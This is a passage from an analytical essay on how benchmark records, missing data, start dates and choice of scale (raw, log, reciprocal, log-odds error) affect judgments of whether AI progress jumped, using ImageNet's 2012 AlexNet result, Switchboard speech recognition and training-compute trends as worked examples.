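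The test itself is a second source of upward bias. A finite set of questions happens to suit some systems, so the top score partly reflects luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives the example of 1,000 programs that each try to predict 20 coin flips. The probability that at least one gets 18 or more right is 18%. In a more realistic case, 100 independent programs, all with a true accuracy of 90%, take a test with 3,000 questions. The best observed accuracy is 91.35% on average, about two and a half standard errors above the true accuracy.

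On ImageNet this bias is tiny. With 100,000 test photographs, the standard error at AlexNet's level is 0.12 points, so even 100 equally good entries would inflate the best score by only 0.3 points. The bias is larger on small benchmarks, and when there are many entries it can keep the record flat despite a real improvement. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new program that is better than 1,000 equal rivals by a margin that counts as significant for a single comparison. It beats the best of their scores only one time in ten.

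Similar programs make similar mistakes, which reduces the upward bias in the best score. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulations, a realistic correlation between programs' mistakes lowers the expected best score among 1,000 programs from 91.7% to 91.4%. They expect the overstatement to shrink as a field matures and its teams settle on variants of one model, as ImageNet teams did after 2012. The amount of luck in the record can therefore change at the same time as the method.

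### How records have arrived on other benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest survey of benchmark histories. It covers 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers with Code, only 51% of which had results from three or more dates. The survey sorted 1,079 record curves by shape, each with at least five entries spread over at least a year. Of these, 460 resembled continuous growth, 378 levelled off early, and 241 were flat for a long time before a burst. Some of the bursts may just be the steps that any running best produces, because the survey did not test the curves against chance.

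Their example of continuous growth is ImageNet, but in their data continuous progress on image classification begins only in 2013. Almost all of that curve comes after AlexNet, so it can't show whether AlexNet caused a break in 2012.

Ott and colleagues measure each step as a share of the total improvement between the first and last results. AlexNet's share is 37% for the ImageNet winners from 2010 to 2016, but it would be 44% if the series had ended in 2014. The measure is useful for comparing benchmarks, but an old jump's share shrinks as better results come in.

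Contests that log every record show progress in more detail. In the speedrun, the median record improved on the previous one by 1.2%. Only six of 91 steps exceeded 20%, and five of those were among the first twelve records. If this is typical, large steps are most common at the start of a series, when there is the least history to judge them by. *Who Moved the Frontier?* also counts 36 of 92 records that combined two or more separate changes, so a single step may reflect more than one idea.

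*Parameter Golf* (2026) describes another language-model contest with fixed rules and finds the pattern of 2012 and 2013 three times. Each of the contest's three phases began with one or two new techniques, which other participants quickly copied. The score was in bits per byte, where lower is better, and most of the 1,430 submissions in the analysis scored between 1.05 and 1.20. A few participants reported scores below 1.0, but none of those scores has been verified. Another 48 entries claimed scores below 0.9, and the analysis excludes them because their programs had probably been exposed to test data. If every claim had counted, the running best would have shown a very large jump.

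Attempts are not really random draws from one pool. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and found that persistent groups combining several institutions were more likely to set records. Ten more attempts by such groups should improve the record more than ten by newcomers, so a plain count of entrants is a rough measure of effort.

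### Dates, missing results and reused tests

A result has several possible dates. ImageNet (2012) released that year's test photographs on 10 July and opened its submission server on 11 September, and the AlexNet paper appeared in December. These dates all fall in the same year, so the choice doesn't affect annual data, but in a monthly series, using December instead of September moves the break by about three months.

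The delay is longer elsewhere. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) plots the record for the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The record stood at 582 for roughly 40 years before a burst of progress. One of the new results appeared in a 2022 preprint, but the standard citation is to a different publication. Mixing preprint and journal dates could make the burst look longer or even reverse the order of its steps.

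The same project accepts a new record only if it beats the old one by a minimum margin, which keeps out rounding errors. The threshold also merges small improvements into larger steps, so gradual progress looks more like a series of jumps.

Missing results have a similar effect. Ott and colleagues estimate that Papers with Code held about a third of the papers that had set records on a sample of 20 datasets. Their estimate rests on only 14 record-setting papers in a random sample of 365, so the true share could plausibly be a fifth or a half. If two records in three are missing at random, the remaining steps are on average about three times too large, and part of the improvement in each step is dated too late.

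Results below the record are even easier to miss. The 2012 workshop programme marked talks by two of AlexNet's rivals, from Oxford and Tokyo, as unpublished work. A history compiled only from papers might omit their results, which would leave the running best unchanged but remove the runner-up from the series for the field.

Papers also tend to understate the scores of competing methods. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on programs that learn from networks of linked data. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly below what another paper had already reported for it. An analyst who takes the old record from the new paper's comparison table will therefore often find a jump that is too large. On one dataset, the best score in successive papers went down, although a true record can only rise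 or stay the same.

Developers may also publish only their favorable scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report their own results with the remaining benchmarks. The differences in estimated ability were not much larger than under random splits, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could have missed a modest bias.

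Repeated use of one test set can produce progress that exists only on that test. Developers learn a little about the test questions from each published score and can tune the next system accordingly. Møllersen and Holsbø cite a study that built a new test set for ImageNet and found accuracy around 10% lower, with the best methods in the same order. If every system lost the same amount of accuracy, jumps and slopes would stay the same, but if the loss grew from year to year, the old test would show a faster trend than the new one.

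One defence is to release a score only when it significantly improves on the previous submission. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) adds that showing only the best score so far limits how much information leaks to developers, as long as there is a single ranking. Several rankings with different weights give developers more information.

Many leaderboards also lack the details needed to apply a frontier definition afterwards. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Its maintainers publish task-by-task results for most submissions, but the leaderboard has no machine-readable description of what it compares. Anyone who wants the best result for a given model or budget has to piece together that information by hand.

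Papers with Code, the main public archive, had more than 1,500 leaderboards before it shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables among the losses that nobody can fully recover. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves a set of evaluation tables, but they have the same gaps as the original.

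A new site under the old name opened in May 2026. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 evaluations after the first week, starting with models that one current software library supports. That approach is sensible for tracking new systems but adds little to the history of older ones. ImageNet's early years are an exception to the general loss, because the organisers' page still lists every 2012 entry, down to the one with an error of 41.0%.

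## How the scale of measurement changes the shape

An analyst can plot the winners' error rates as percentages, logarithms or reciprocals. On the percentage scale, equal distances mean equal numbers of percentage points. On the logarithmic scale, they mean equal proportions, so a fall from 20% to 10% covers the same distance as a fall from 4% to 2%. The reciprocal, 1 divided by the error rate, is the average number of photographs per mistake, which rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 33.4 in 2016. The winners rank in the same order on all three scales, but each scale favours a different reading of 2012.

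### The ImageNet winners on three scales

The table shows how much each winner improved on the one before. The last two columns use unrounded errors where these are available.

| Year | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in raw error (points) | Fall in log error | Rise in photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.34 | 2.4 |
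| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.57 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 13.0 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 5.4 |

In raw error, AlexNet's step is by far the largest, which suggests a jump. In log error, the steps of 2014 and 2015 are both larger than AlexNet's. The main contrast is between the small step of 2011 and the four larger ones that follow, as one would expect from a bend. In the reciprocal of error, the steps grow every year through 2015, much like a smooth acceleration, and AlexNet's is the second smallest of the six.

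Least-squares fitting gives the same result as visual inspection. The next table gives the sum of squared residuals for each shape as a percentage of the straight line's on the same scale, so lower is better. The jump, the bend and the quadratic each have three free values, so comparing their fits is fair.

| Shape | Raw error | Log error | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 100 | 100 |
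| Jump in 2012 | 27 | 90 | 48 |
| Bend in 2012 | 61 | 55 | 26 |
| Quadratic | 42 | 72 | 17 |
| Jump and bend in 2012 | 25 | 40 | 26 |

Of the three models, the jump fits best in raw error, the bend in log error, and the smooth curve in reciprocal error. On the log and reciprocal scales, the jump-only model puts the jump at AlexNet in the wrong direction, toward higher error. The model uses the same slope before and after the jump, and the fast progress of the later years largely determines that slope. The jump goes the wrong way because a line that steep through the 2010 and 2011 results would predict a lower error for 2012 than AlexNet achieved.

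The log scale also removes the main argument against replacing the jump with a slightly earlier bend, because the lines before and after 2012 meet only 0.9 years before the break, compared with 7.5 years in raw error. A single bend in 2011, where the rate rises from 0.07 to 0.45 a year, fits almost as well as a jump and a bend together in 2012 and uses one fewer free parameter. The smooth curve's advantage on the reciprocal scale is less secure, because it holds only if the break date stays at 2012. A bend in 2013 would bring the figure down to 10.

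The scale also affects whether image recognition seems to have slowed as it approached human accuracy. In raw error the falls shrink after 2014. In log error, one straight line through all seven winners accounts for 97% of the variation, so progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady. There is still a case for a discontinuity in 2012 on this scale, because AlexNet's step was five times the one before it, but that comparison has only one earlier step to go on. (The small step of 2016 is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The 2017 winner adds 0.28 in log error and 11.0 photographs per mistake.)

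### AlexNet in years of earlier progress

One way to compare scales with different units is to convert everything into years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group does it: divide the new step by the earlier yearly rate, then subtract the years that actually passed. If f is the transform and y the error, AlexNet's lead in years is

[f(y(2012)) − f(y(2011))] / [f(y(2011)) − f(y(2010))] − 1

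Raw error fell by 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken 3.9 years, so the 2012 result was about three years ahead of the earlier trend. The same improvement equals 5.1 years of earlier progress when measured in log error and 6.7 years when measured in the reciprocal of error, which gives leads of about four and six years.

AlexNet's lead is longest on the reciprocal scale, even though its step looks least remarkable there. The lead calculation compares 2012 only with 2011, when the reciprocal had barely moved, while the table also shows the much larger gains that came later. At the end of 2012, the step would have looked most surprising on the reciprocal scale, but by 2016 it looked like an early part of an acceleration.

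All three figures depend heavily on the 2011 result. If that year's winner had an error rate of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's lead would have been about eight years in raw error, just over ten in log error and fourteen on the reciprocal scale. The log and reciprocal figures would then have passed the group's ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The group requires at least two earlier data points, and ImageNet had exactly two.

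Because the record was so short, AI Impacts treated the earlier trend as a straight line for simplicity, then asked on which scale that was most plausible. It considered raw error the least plausible of the three. Reducing error from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%, though both are drops of one percentage point. This is a good reason to doubt the raw scale, but it doesn't show which of the other two is better.

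### Reasons for choosing a scale

Raw scores have a floor and a ceiling, which eventually make even steady improvement look slow. These limits also distort comparisons between models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that models eventually converge on any bounded measure, even if their computing budgets grow exponentially further apart. They may not converge on an unbounded measure. The gap between models near the top of a benchmark can therefore shrink entirely because of how the benchmark is scored.

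Log error removes the limit at 0% error but not the one at 100%. A program that improves from 99% wrong to 98% wrong doubles its number of right answers, but its log error falls by only 0.01. *Log-odds*, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, remove both limits in the same way, and the same improvement raises them by 0.70. For ImageNet the choice of scale matters little, because the errors were already fairly low. The yearly gains in log-odds are 0.12, 0.57, 0.39, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.18, the same pattern as in log error.

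Log-odds also follow from a simple model of testing, in which the chance of a right answer is an S-shaped logistic function of a program's ability minus the question's difficulty. Equal gains in ability then produce equal gains in log-odds. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses such a curve to turn benchmark scores into units of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that going from 27% to 50% then counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% as two, purely because of the assumed curve. It is hard to tell from the data whether the curve is right. Lewis reports that a straight line cut off at both ends explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad picture, but it matters more when comparing two particular gaps.

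Elo ratings, used in chess, are rescaled log-odds. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. If each photograph is treated as a game against the same opponent, AlexNet gained 99 points over the previous winner, while the winners of 2014 and 2015 gained 108 and 114 over their predecessors. Elo has a clear meaning in games because players are trying to win. Even there, Lewis notes that a chess engine that never loses to people is not infinitely better at chess.

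Speech recognition uses *word error rate*: the number of wrong, missing and wrongly inserted words, divided by the number of words spoken. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%, where log error is still defined but log-odds are not. The natural scale depends on who is using the transcript. For someone correcting it, the raw rate is useful because the work grows roughly with the number of errors. A reader may care more about the reciprocal, which measures how far apart the errors are.

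Wrong labels complicate all the scales that stretch small errors. If some answers in the key are wrong, a perfect program would still have a positive error, and the analyst should measure distance from that floor and not from zero. Estimates of the floor differ enormously:

- Russakovsky and colleagues found about five wrong labels in a sample of 1,500 test photographs, or 0.3%.
- Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs, which developers use to check their programs. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the photographs deserved several labels.
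- *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an estimate of about 20% for the same set.

The two larger figures can't be the floor for the contest, because the 2017 winner had an error of 2.25%. A program can score below those figures because it can learn to reproduce some of the labeling mistakes from similar labels in its training data, and its five guesses can cover several objects in one picture. A more useful estimate comes from the errors of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same 1,500 photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 24 of them to pictures with several objects, and the five wrong labels account for about five more. If no program could avoid any of these errors, the floor would be 1.9%.

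Subtracting two points from every winner's error before taking logarithms gives yearly steps of 0.10, 0.50, 0.39, 0.74, 1.09 and 0.46. AlexNet's step hardly changes, but the 2015 step grows by three quarters and becomes by far the largest. The log series now looks more like an acceleration than a bend. A floor of two points is probably too high, but the choice of floor depends on a guess about a few dozen photographs, and that guess is enough to change the shape.

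Wrong labels matter even more for today's best systems. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult pictures, about half from ImageNet. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors are on images that reviewers flagged as mislabelled. If 45 of a model's 100 errors are of this kind and its successor halves the other 55, total error falls by only 27.5%. That is a log step of 0.32, compared with 0.69 for halving the total error.

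Correcting the labels can also change the gap between kinds of system. With the new labels from Volkov and colleagues, accuracy on the first guess rises by up to 1.2% for models trained on labelled pictures and by 5–6% for large language models that also handle images. If a record moved from the first kind of model to the second, the old labels would make the step look too small. However, some of the gain comes from more lenient marking, because any of several valid labels now counts as correct.

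### What a change of scale can and cannot create

Suppose the error follows a straight line, y = a + b·t, and f is a smooth transform. By the chain rule, the slope on the new scale is

f′(y)·b

where f′(y) is how steeply f rises or falls at y. Unless f is itself a straight line, this slope changes as the error changes, so steady progress on one scale speeds up or slows down on another. In log error, the rate of progress is |b|/y. If the error falls by 4 points a year, the rate is 0.14 at an error of 28% and 1.0 at an error of 4%, seven times as fast. For the reciprocal, the rate is proportional to |b|/y², and the same fall makes it 49 times as fast.

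With yearly results, such a curve is easy to mistake for a bend. An error that falls from 28% to 4% in six equal steps produces log steps of 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.41 and 0.69. An analyst with seven noisy points might well describe this as slow progress followed by fast progress and look for a cause in the fourth or fifth year.

A smooth transform can't create a truly sharp corner, though. At a bend, the slope changes from b to b + g, but y does not jump. A smooth transform f therefore multiplies both slopes by the same f′(y), which leaves their ratio unchanged. Only a transform with a corner of its own, such as a score capped at some maximum, can add one.

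A continuous change of scale cannot create a jump. If y(t) and f are both continuous, then f(y(t)) is too, so as two dates move closer together, the difference between their values shrinks to zero on either scale. A continuous f also cannot remove a real jump, provided that it gives different errors different values. A pass mark can do both. It can create a jump because scores one question below and one question above it get different results, and it can hide a jump between two scores on the same side.

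For a small jump, even the size in years stays roughly the same when the scale changes. A jump of d becomes roughly f′(y)·d and a yearly rate of b becomes roughly f′(y)·b, so their ratio, the size in years, is still about d/b. AlexNet's jump is too large for this approximation. It removed more than a third of the remaining error, and f′ changes considerably over that range, so its lead in years depends on the scale.

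This protection depends on seeing the whole curve, but annual contests show only one point per year. If a program's log-odds of success on a test rise by exactly 3 a year, from −4.5 to 4.5, its accuracy in four annual contests is 1%, 18%, 82% and 99%. The middle step of 64 points looks like a jump, although the log-odds rose no faster that year than in the others. With monthly tests, the largest step would be about 6 points, and the curve would show no gap.

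*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that very large jumps in performance appear to be rare, especially when researchers measure models at fairly close steps in computing power. It also discusses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This technique outperforms simpler prompting only above a certain scale, but its average performance improves smoothly as models approach that scale.

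A record takes the better of two such curves. Where the new method overtakes the old one, the record bends without a gap, because the curves have the same height at the crossing. This may be the most serious challenge to reading 2012 as a jump. The contest has no scores for deep networks before 2012, when AlexNet was already far ahead. If deep networks had entered every month, the record might have shown a bend at the crossing, perhaps well before AlexNet. It would still have shown a jump if AlexNet's own advances arrived all at once. The annual winning scores are consistent with either a bend or a jump.

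### Whether capability has a natural vertical axis

One sceptical view is that no scale for AI capability makes claims about the speed of progress meaningful. Saying that progress sped up requires an interval scale, on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that a benchmark score usually shows only which system is better, not how much better it is in the ability people care about.

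Lizka (2026) makes the same case in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describing a typical benchmark as a mix of tasks that stretches some regions of ability and compresses others. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 difficult math problems in its original tiers, so a sudden gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. These might reflect a broad improvement in math, or they might be similar problems that all depended on one missing skill. The curve looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires the list of newly solved problems.

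The sceptical argument is strongest for a record series, because a record only improves. Any such series is a straight line on a scale that replaces each winner's error with the year of the win, so that 28.2% becomes 2010, 25.8% becomes 2011, 16.4% becomes 2012, and so on. The winners then advance by one unit a year, with no jump or change in slope. This scale preserves the order of the winners, as the logarithm does. If the data provide only that order, the continuity reading can't be wrong.

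That scale is much less attractive when applied to a second series, the runners-up. Linear interpolation between the winners puts the 2012 runner-up at 2010.8, the 2013 runner-up at 2012.7 and the 2014 runner-up at 2013.9. The runners-up therefore advance by 1.9 years in one year and by 1.2 in the next, on a scale built to make progress look steady. A transform tailored to one record generally fails to straighten another. This partly answers the sceptics, because there is more reason to use a scale that makes sense of several series than one that suits only one. But fitting several series still doesn't prove that the scale's units are equal amounts of ability.

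Lewis's main example is the *time horizon* used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If ability is proportional to minutes, that update was a greater advance than everything in AI before it, which Lewis finds absurd. On a log scale it was 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight doublings from one minute to Opus 4.5. Lewis also finds that each doubling corresponds to roughly six more percentage points on METR's tasks, so the steep curve in minutes and the gradual one in percentage points show nearly the same results on different axes.

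The example shows that minutes are a poor unit for general ability. It also counts against the most extreme scepticism, the view that only the order of scores matters. If that were true, no scale would be absurd. Lewis accepts this and grants that ability is closer to linear in the Epoch index than in, say, its 250th power. People can often tell a large gap from a small one without being able to measure either, which is enough to reject absurd scales but not to choose between the log and the reciprocal for ImageNet.

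### Ways to choose a scale anyway

A common approach is to pick a scale on which the earlier trend was straight, then look for a departure from it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of time horizons because this makes them roughly linear. AI Impacts also expects trends to be linear or exponential unless they are clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when the case is ambiguous. The approach works well when there is a long record before the suspected break. The analyst has to choose the scale using only that earlier record, since a scale chosen to straighten the whole series may remove the change being looked for.

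Choosing the scale on which earlier results form a straight line doesn't work for ImageNet in 2012. The only earlier results are from 2010 and 2011, and two points lie on a straight line on every scale.

Another answer is to measure something that matters in its own right. Lizka trusts time horizons, the speed-up people get from AI help, and the profits of AI agents more than the percentage of tasks solved. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* similarly recommends a measure that reflects how people value improvements in the area, and warns that this value may be a highly non-linear function of capability.

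ImageNet error rates can also be tied to more than one practical quantity. If a person corrects every mistake in the contest's 100,000 test photographs, the work is proportional to the error rate. AlexNet would have saved about 9,400 corrections compared with the 2011 winner, and the 2015 winner about 3,100 compared with the 2014 winner. If a program instead sorts photographs unattended until its first mistake, the relevant quantity is the number of photographs per mistake. AlexNet increased that number by about 2, and the 2015 winner by about 13. Progress therefore jumped in 2012 when measured by corrections saved, but accelerated until 2015 when measured by photographs per mistake. Each measure is valid for its own use, but neither measures image recognition in general.

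Lewis regards economic indicators as the least bad summary of AI progress. They have equal units and relate to things people care about. But they also depend on prices, habits and how quickly firms adopt a new tool, so a break in revenue could come years after a break in performance, or without one.

The remaining option is to fix the scale before seeing the results. This prevents an analyst from trying several scales and reporting the one with the most striking break, though it doesn't make the chosen scale correct. Analysts can't do this for ImageNet, because everyone in the field already knows the winning error rates. The best substitute is to report the results on every plausible scale and keep only the conclusions that hold on all of them. AI Impacts' verdict holds on all three scales, because AlexNet's lead is shorter than ten years on each, but the claim that 2012 was a jump and not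 a bend does not. Analysts can still fix the scale in advance for newer measures. Epoch AI has published its choice of the logarithm, so they can use that scale for later time horizons, though it wasn't fixed in advance for the ones that led to that choice.

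## Start dates, uneven gaps and replaced benchmarks

ImageNet's competition began only two years before AlexNet, so nobody had to decide where to start the earlier trend. With a longer record, the analyst has to choose a first year, and that choice affects the slope that later results are compared with. In a straight line fitted to n yearly results, a one-point error in the first result changes the slope by 6/(n(n + 1)) points a year, which is 0.5 with three results, 0.2 with five and about 0.05 with ten.

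### Speech recognition before and after 2011

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers have tested speech recognition programs on it since 1994, and around 2011 they began replacing the older statistical models of speech sounds with deep neural networks. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews the previous twenty years of word error rates. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) adds Microsoft's 5.8%, and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) gives the best published result as of June 2022.

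| Year | Word error rate (%) | Test recordings | Yearly fall in log error since previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43 | 1995 evaluation | – |
| 2000 | 19.3 | 2000 test | 0.16 |
| 2004 | 15.2 | 2004 evaluation | 0.06 |
| 2015 | 8.0 | 2000 test | 0.06 |
| 2017 | 5.8 | 2000 test | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 4.3 | 2000 test | 0.06 |

Whether neural networks appear to have sped up progress depends on the start date and on how the analyst fills gaps in the record. A line fitted to log error from 1995 to 2004 falls by 0.12 a year and predicts an error of 4.3% for 2015. The actual figure was 8.0%, so the neural network years look like a slowdown. A line fitted from 2000 to 2004 predicts 7.9%, so nothing seems to have changed. An analyst who starts in 2004 and assumes that the record stayed at 15.2% until 2011 finds no progress for seven years, then a fall in log error of 0.16 a year.

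The blogger srconstantin's view is close to the last reading, that accuracy on conversational speech was levelling off until neural networks produced a discontinuity in 2011. But 0.16 a year is also the rate from 1995 to 2000, so over the longer record the plateau is the unusual part and 2011 marks a return to the earlier rate.

Neither the plateau nor the fast progress of the 1990s is firmly established. Saon and colleagues place the peak of the older methods in 2004, which supports a plateau, but they list no result between that year and the arrival of neural networks. Stolcke and Droppo describe conversational speech as a task from government-sponsored evaluations of about a decade earlier, so the plateau may exist partly because fewer groups were competing for the record. The steep fall of the late 1990s is uncertain because the 1995 and 2000 figures come from different recordings.

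An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing the first year for a reason unrelated to the result, such as the year the test last changed, and by repeating the fit with other first years. Epoch AI repeated its fit this way in a study of what drives the growth of training runs, and got very similar results with first years from 2017 to 2019. On Switchboard the results change with the first year, so the record alone isn't enough to decide what happened in 2011.

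### Training compute, where the start date hardly matters

The record for *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, is much longer. Training compute is an input, not a measure of performance, but its record has enough data points to show a change in slope. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which computer chips improved. Afterwards it doubled about every 6 months.

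Sevilla and colleagues tried both 2010 and 2012 as the start of the new period and saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition. The table gives their fits without the unusually large systems of the later period.

| New period starts | Doubling time before (months) | Doubling time after (months) | Operations at end of earlier line | Operations at start of later line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 | 5.6 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
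| 2012 | 19.6 | 5.7 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The doubling times barely change because there are 19 systems before 2010 and more than 70 after it, and shifting the date by two years moves only a handful of them from one line to the other.

The gap between the lines is much less stable. It is a factor of two with a 2010 start and about thirteen with a 2012 start, so an analyst who looked only at the second row might report a jump at AlexNet. Dividing the gap by the change in slope shows where the lines meet, which is around 2009 in both rows. A bend slightly before 2010 therefore accounts for both fits, and the thirteenfold gap comes from putting the break too late.

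Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 for historical reasons, which is better than searching the series for the most striking date. Researchers were training convolutional networks on graphics processors by 2006, and by 2010 some networks had as many hidden layers as AlexNet. The leading speech recognition laboratories had also turned to deep learning before the 2012 ImageNet competition. This is decent evidence that the inputs to the field changed course before its most famous result, but it doesn't show when performance changed course.

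In an earlier and better-known analysis, published in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, based on 15 systems released between 2012 and 2018. The small sample isn't the main reason for the difference, because Sevilla and colleagues still got 3.7 months from 31 systems when they restricted their own data to roughly the same window, from AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017.

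The doubling time was 4.5 months from AlphaZero to February 2022, but 5.7 months over the whole period from AlexNet to 2022. Growth was faster both before and after AlphaZero than over the whole period because the two trend lines don't meet. The first ends near 10²¹ operations, raised by a few very large systems that played board games, and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that.

Sevilla and colleagues conclude that a separate group of very large, expensive systems split off from the main trend in late 2015, and that the 3.4-month figure mixes the two groups. They admit that they first picked the large systems by eye and set a numerical threshold afterwards. Whatever the explanation, the choice of window matters to a forecaster, because over five years a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth by a factor of about 205,000, while 5.7 months means about 1,500.

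Allowing a jump also changes the estimated growth rate. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI fitted trends to the systems that ranked among the ten largest at their release. Estimated growth after a break in 2018 was 3.3-fold a year when the lines had to join and 4.4-fold when a jump was allowed. The difference was again largely due to two of the board-game systems.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives the current figure as fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. That is close to the 2022 estimate, though the new figure covers only the leading language models.

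### Results at uneven intervals

The simplest mistake with uneven dates is to fit a line to the results by their order instead of their dates. On Switchboard, log error fell by about 0.06 per year both between the second and third results (0.24 over four years) and between the third and fourth (0.64 over eleven years). If the results are spaced evenly, the later drop looks nearly three times as steep, and neural networks appear to have sped up progress.

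Plotting systems by order of appearance instead of date can also make steady growth look like a slowdown. Epoch AI lists five notable systems with known training compute for 2010, five for 2011 and 14 for 2014, and estimates that training compute has grown 4.7-fold a year since 2010. At that steady rate, compute rises by 36% from one system to the next when there are five a year, but by only 12% when there are 14.

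Calendar dates solve that problem, but they show only when an improvement was measured. The improvement itself came at some point between the previous result and the new one. If every moment in that gap is equally likely, dating the improvement to the new result makes it late by half the gap on average, or five and a half years for the Switchboard step from 2004 to 2015.

Since a record can't get worse, the 2011 record must have been between the 2004 result of 15.2% and the 2015 result of 8.0%, if the two tests were comparable. If it was still 15.2%, there was no progress from 2004 to 2011, and log error then fell by 0.16 a year. If it was already 8.0%, log error fell by 0.09 a year until 2011 and then stayed the same. Progress sped up after 2011 if that year's record was above 10.1%, and slowed down if it was below.

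Outside evidence can narrow this down. Saon and colleagues report that by 2015 several groups could easily reach 12–14% with fairly simple neural networks. If the record in 2011 was no better than that, progress sped up from 0.01–0.03 a year to 0.10–0.14. Without such evidence, the analyst can place each improvement at many dates within its gap, refit the model each time and report the range of answers.

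Repeating the last record every year to fill the gaps would turn six Switchboard results into 28 yearly points. A standard regression would then give standard errors about half as large as they should be, since √(28/6) is about 2.2. The filled-in series also stays flat at 15.2% through 2014 and drops sharply in 2015, so filling the gap creates a jump.

A repeated value carries some information if people tried to beat the record and failed, so an analyst should list when researchers ran the test as well as the records. But a failed attempt only shows that the record wasn't beaten that year, and doesn't provide a new measurement of its value.

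### Borrowing a trend from older benchmarks

The trend in image recognition before 2010 has to come from tests other than ImageNet. The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge ran from 2005 to 2012 and overlapped with ImageNet's first three rounds. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, goes back further. According to srconstantin, the best error rate on MNIST fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten and 0.23% within fifteen.

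MNIST has the same start-date problem as Switchboard. Between 2008 and 2013 log error fell by 0.11 a year, which is less than double the average rate since 1998 but about twenty times the rate since 2003. Convolutional networks were also among the best programs on MNIST as early as 1998, so its record doesn't show how fast hand-designed methods were improving.

The most cautious way to combine an old benchmark with a new one is to give each its own intercept and let them share a slope:

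y_k(t) = a_k + b·t + d·1[t ≥ τ] + g·max(0, t − τ) + e_k(t)

Here y_k(t) is the record on benchmark k, a_k is that benchmark's own level, and the other terms mean what they did for a single series. Since a_k absorbs differences in difficulty between benchmarks, nobody has to judge how hard one is compared with another.

Taking the slope from older contests could make the ImageNet comparison much more precise. The prediction for 2012 from two results has variance 5σ², mostly because the slope has to be estimated from those two results. If older contests gave the slope exactly, the two results would be needed only to estimate the trend's height, and the variance would fall to 0.5σ². The standard deviation of AlexNet's gap from the trend would then halve, from 2.4σ to 1.2σ.

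This depends on progress being equally fast on both benchmarks, which is doubtful when one is ImageNet and the other tests recognising digits or transcribing telephone calls. The ImageNet winners' log error fell by 0.37 a year on average, more than twice the fastest rate in the Switchboard table. Two contests for recognising objects in photographs would be a better match.

Separate intercepts can also hide a jump. If the field changes benchmarks in the same year as it makes a sudden advance, the new benchmark's intercept absorbs the advance. AlexNet's jump remains visible because ImageNet had already been in use as a benchmark for two years.

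### Linking benchmarks through shared systems

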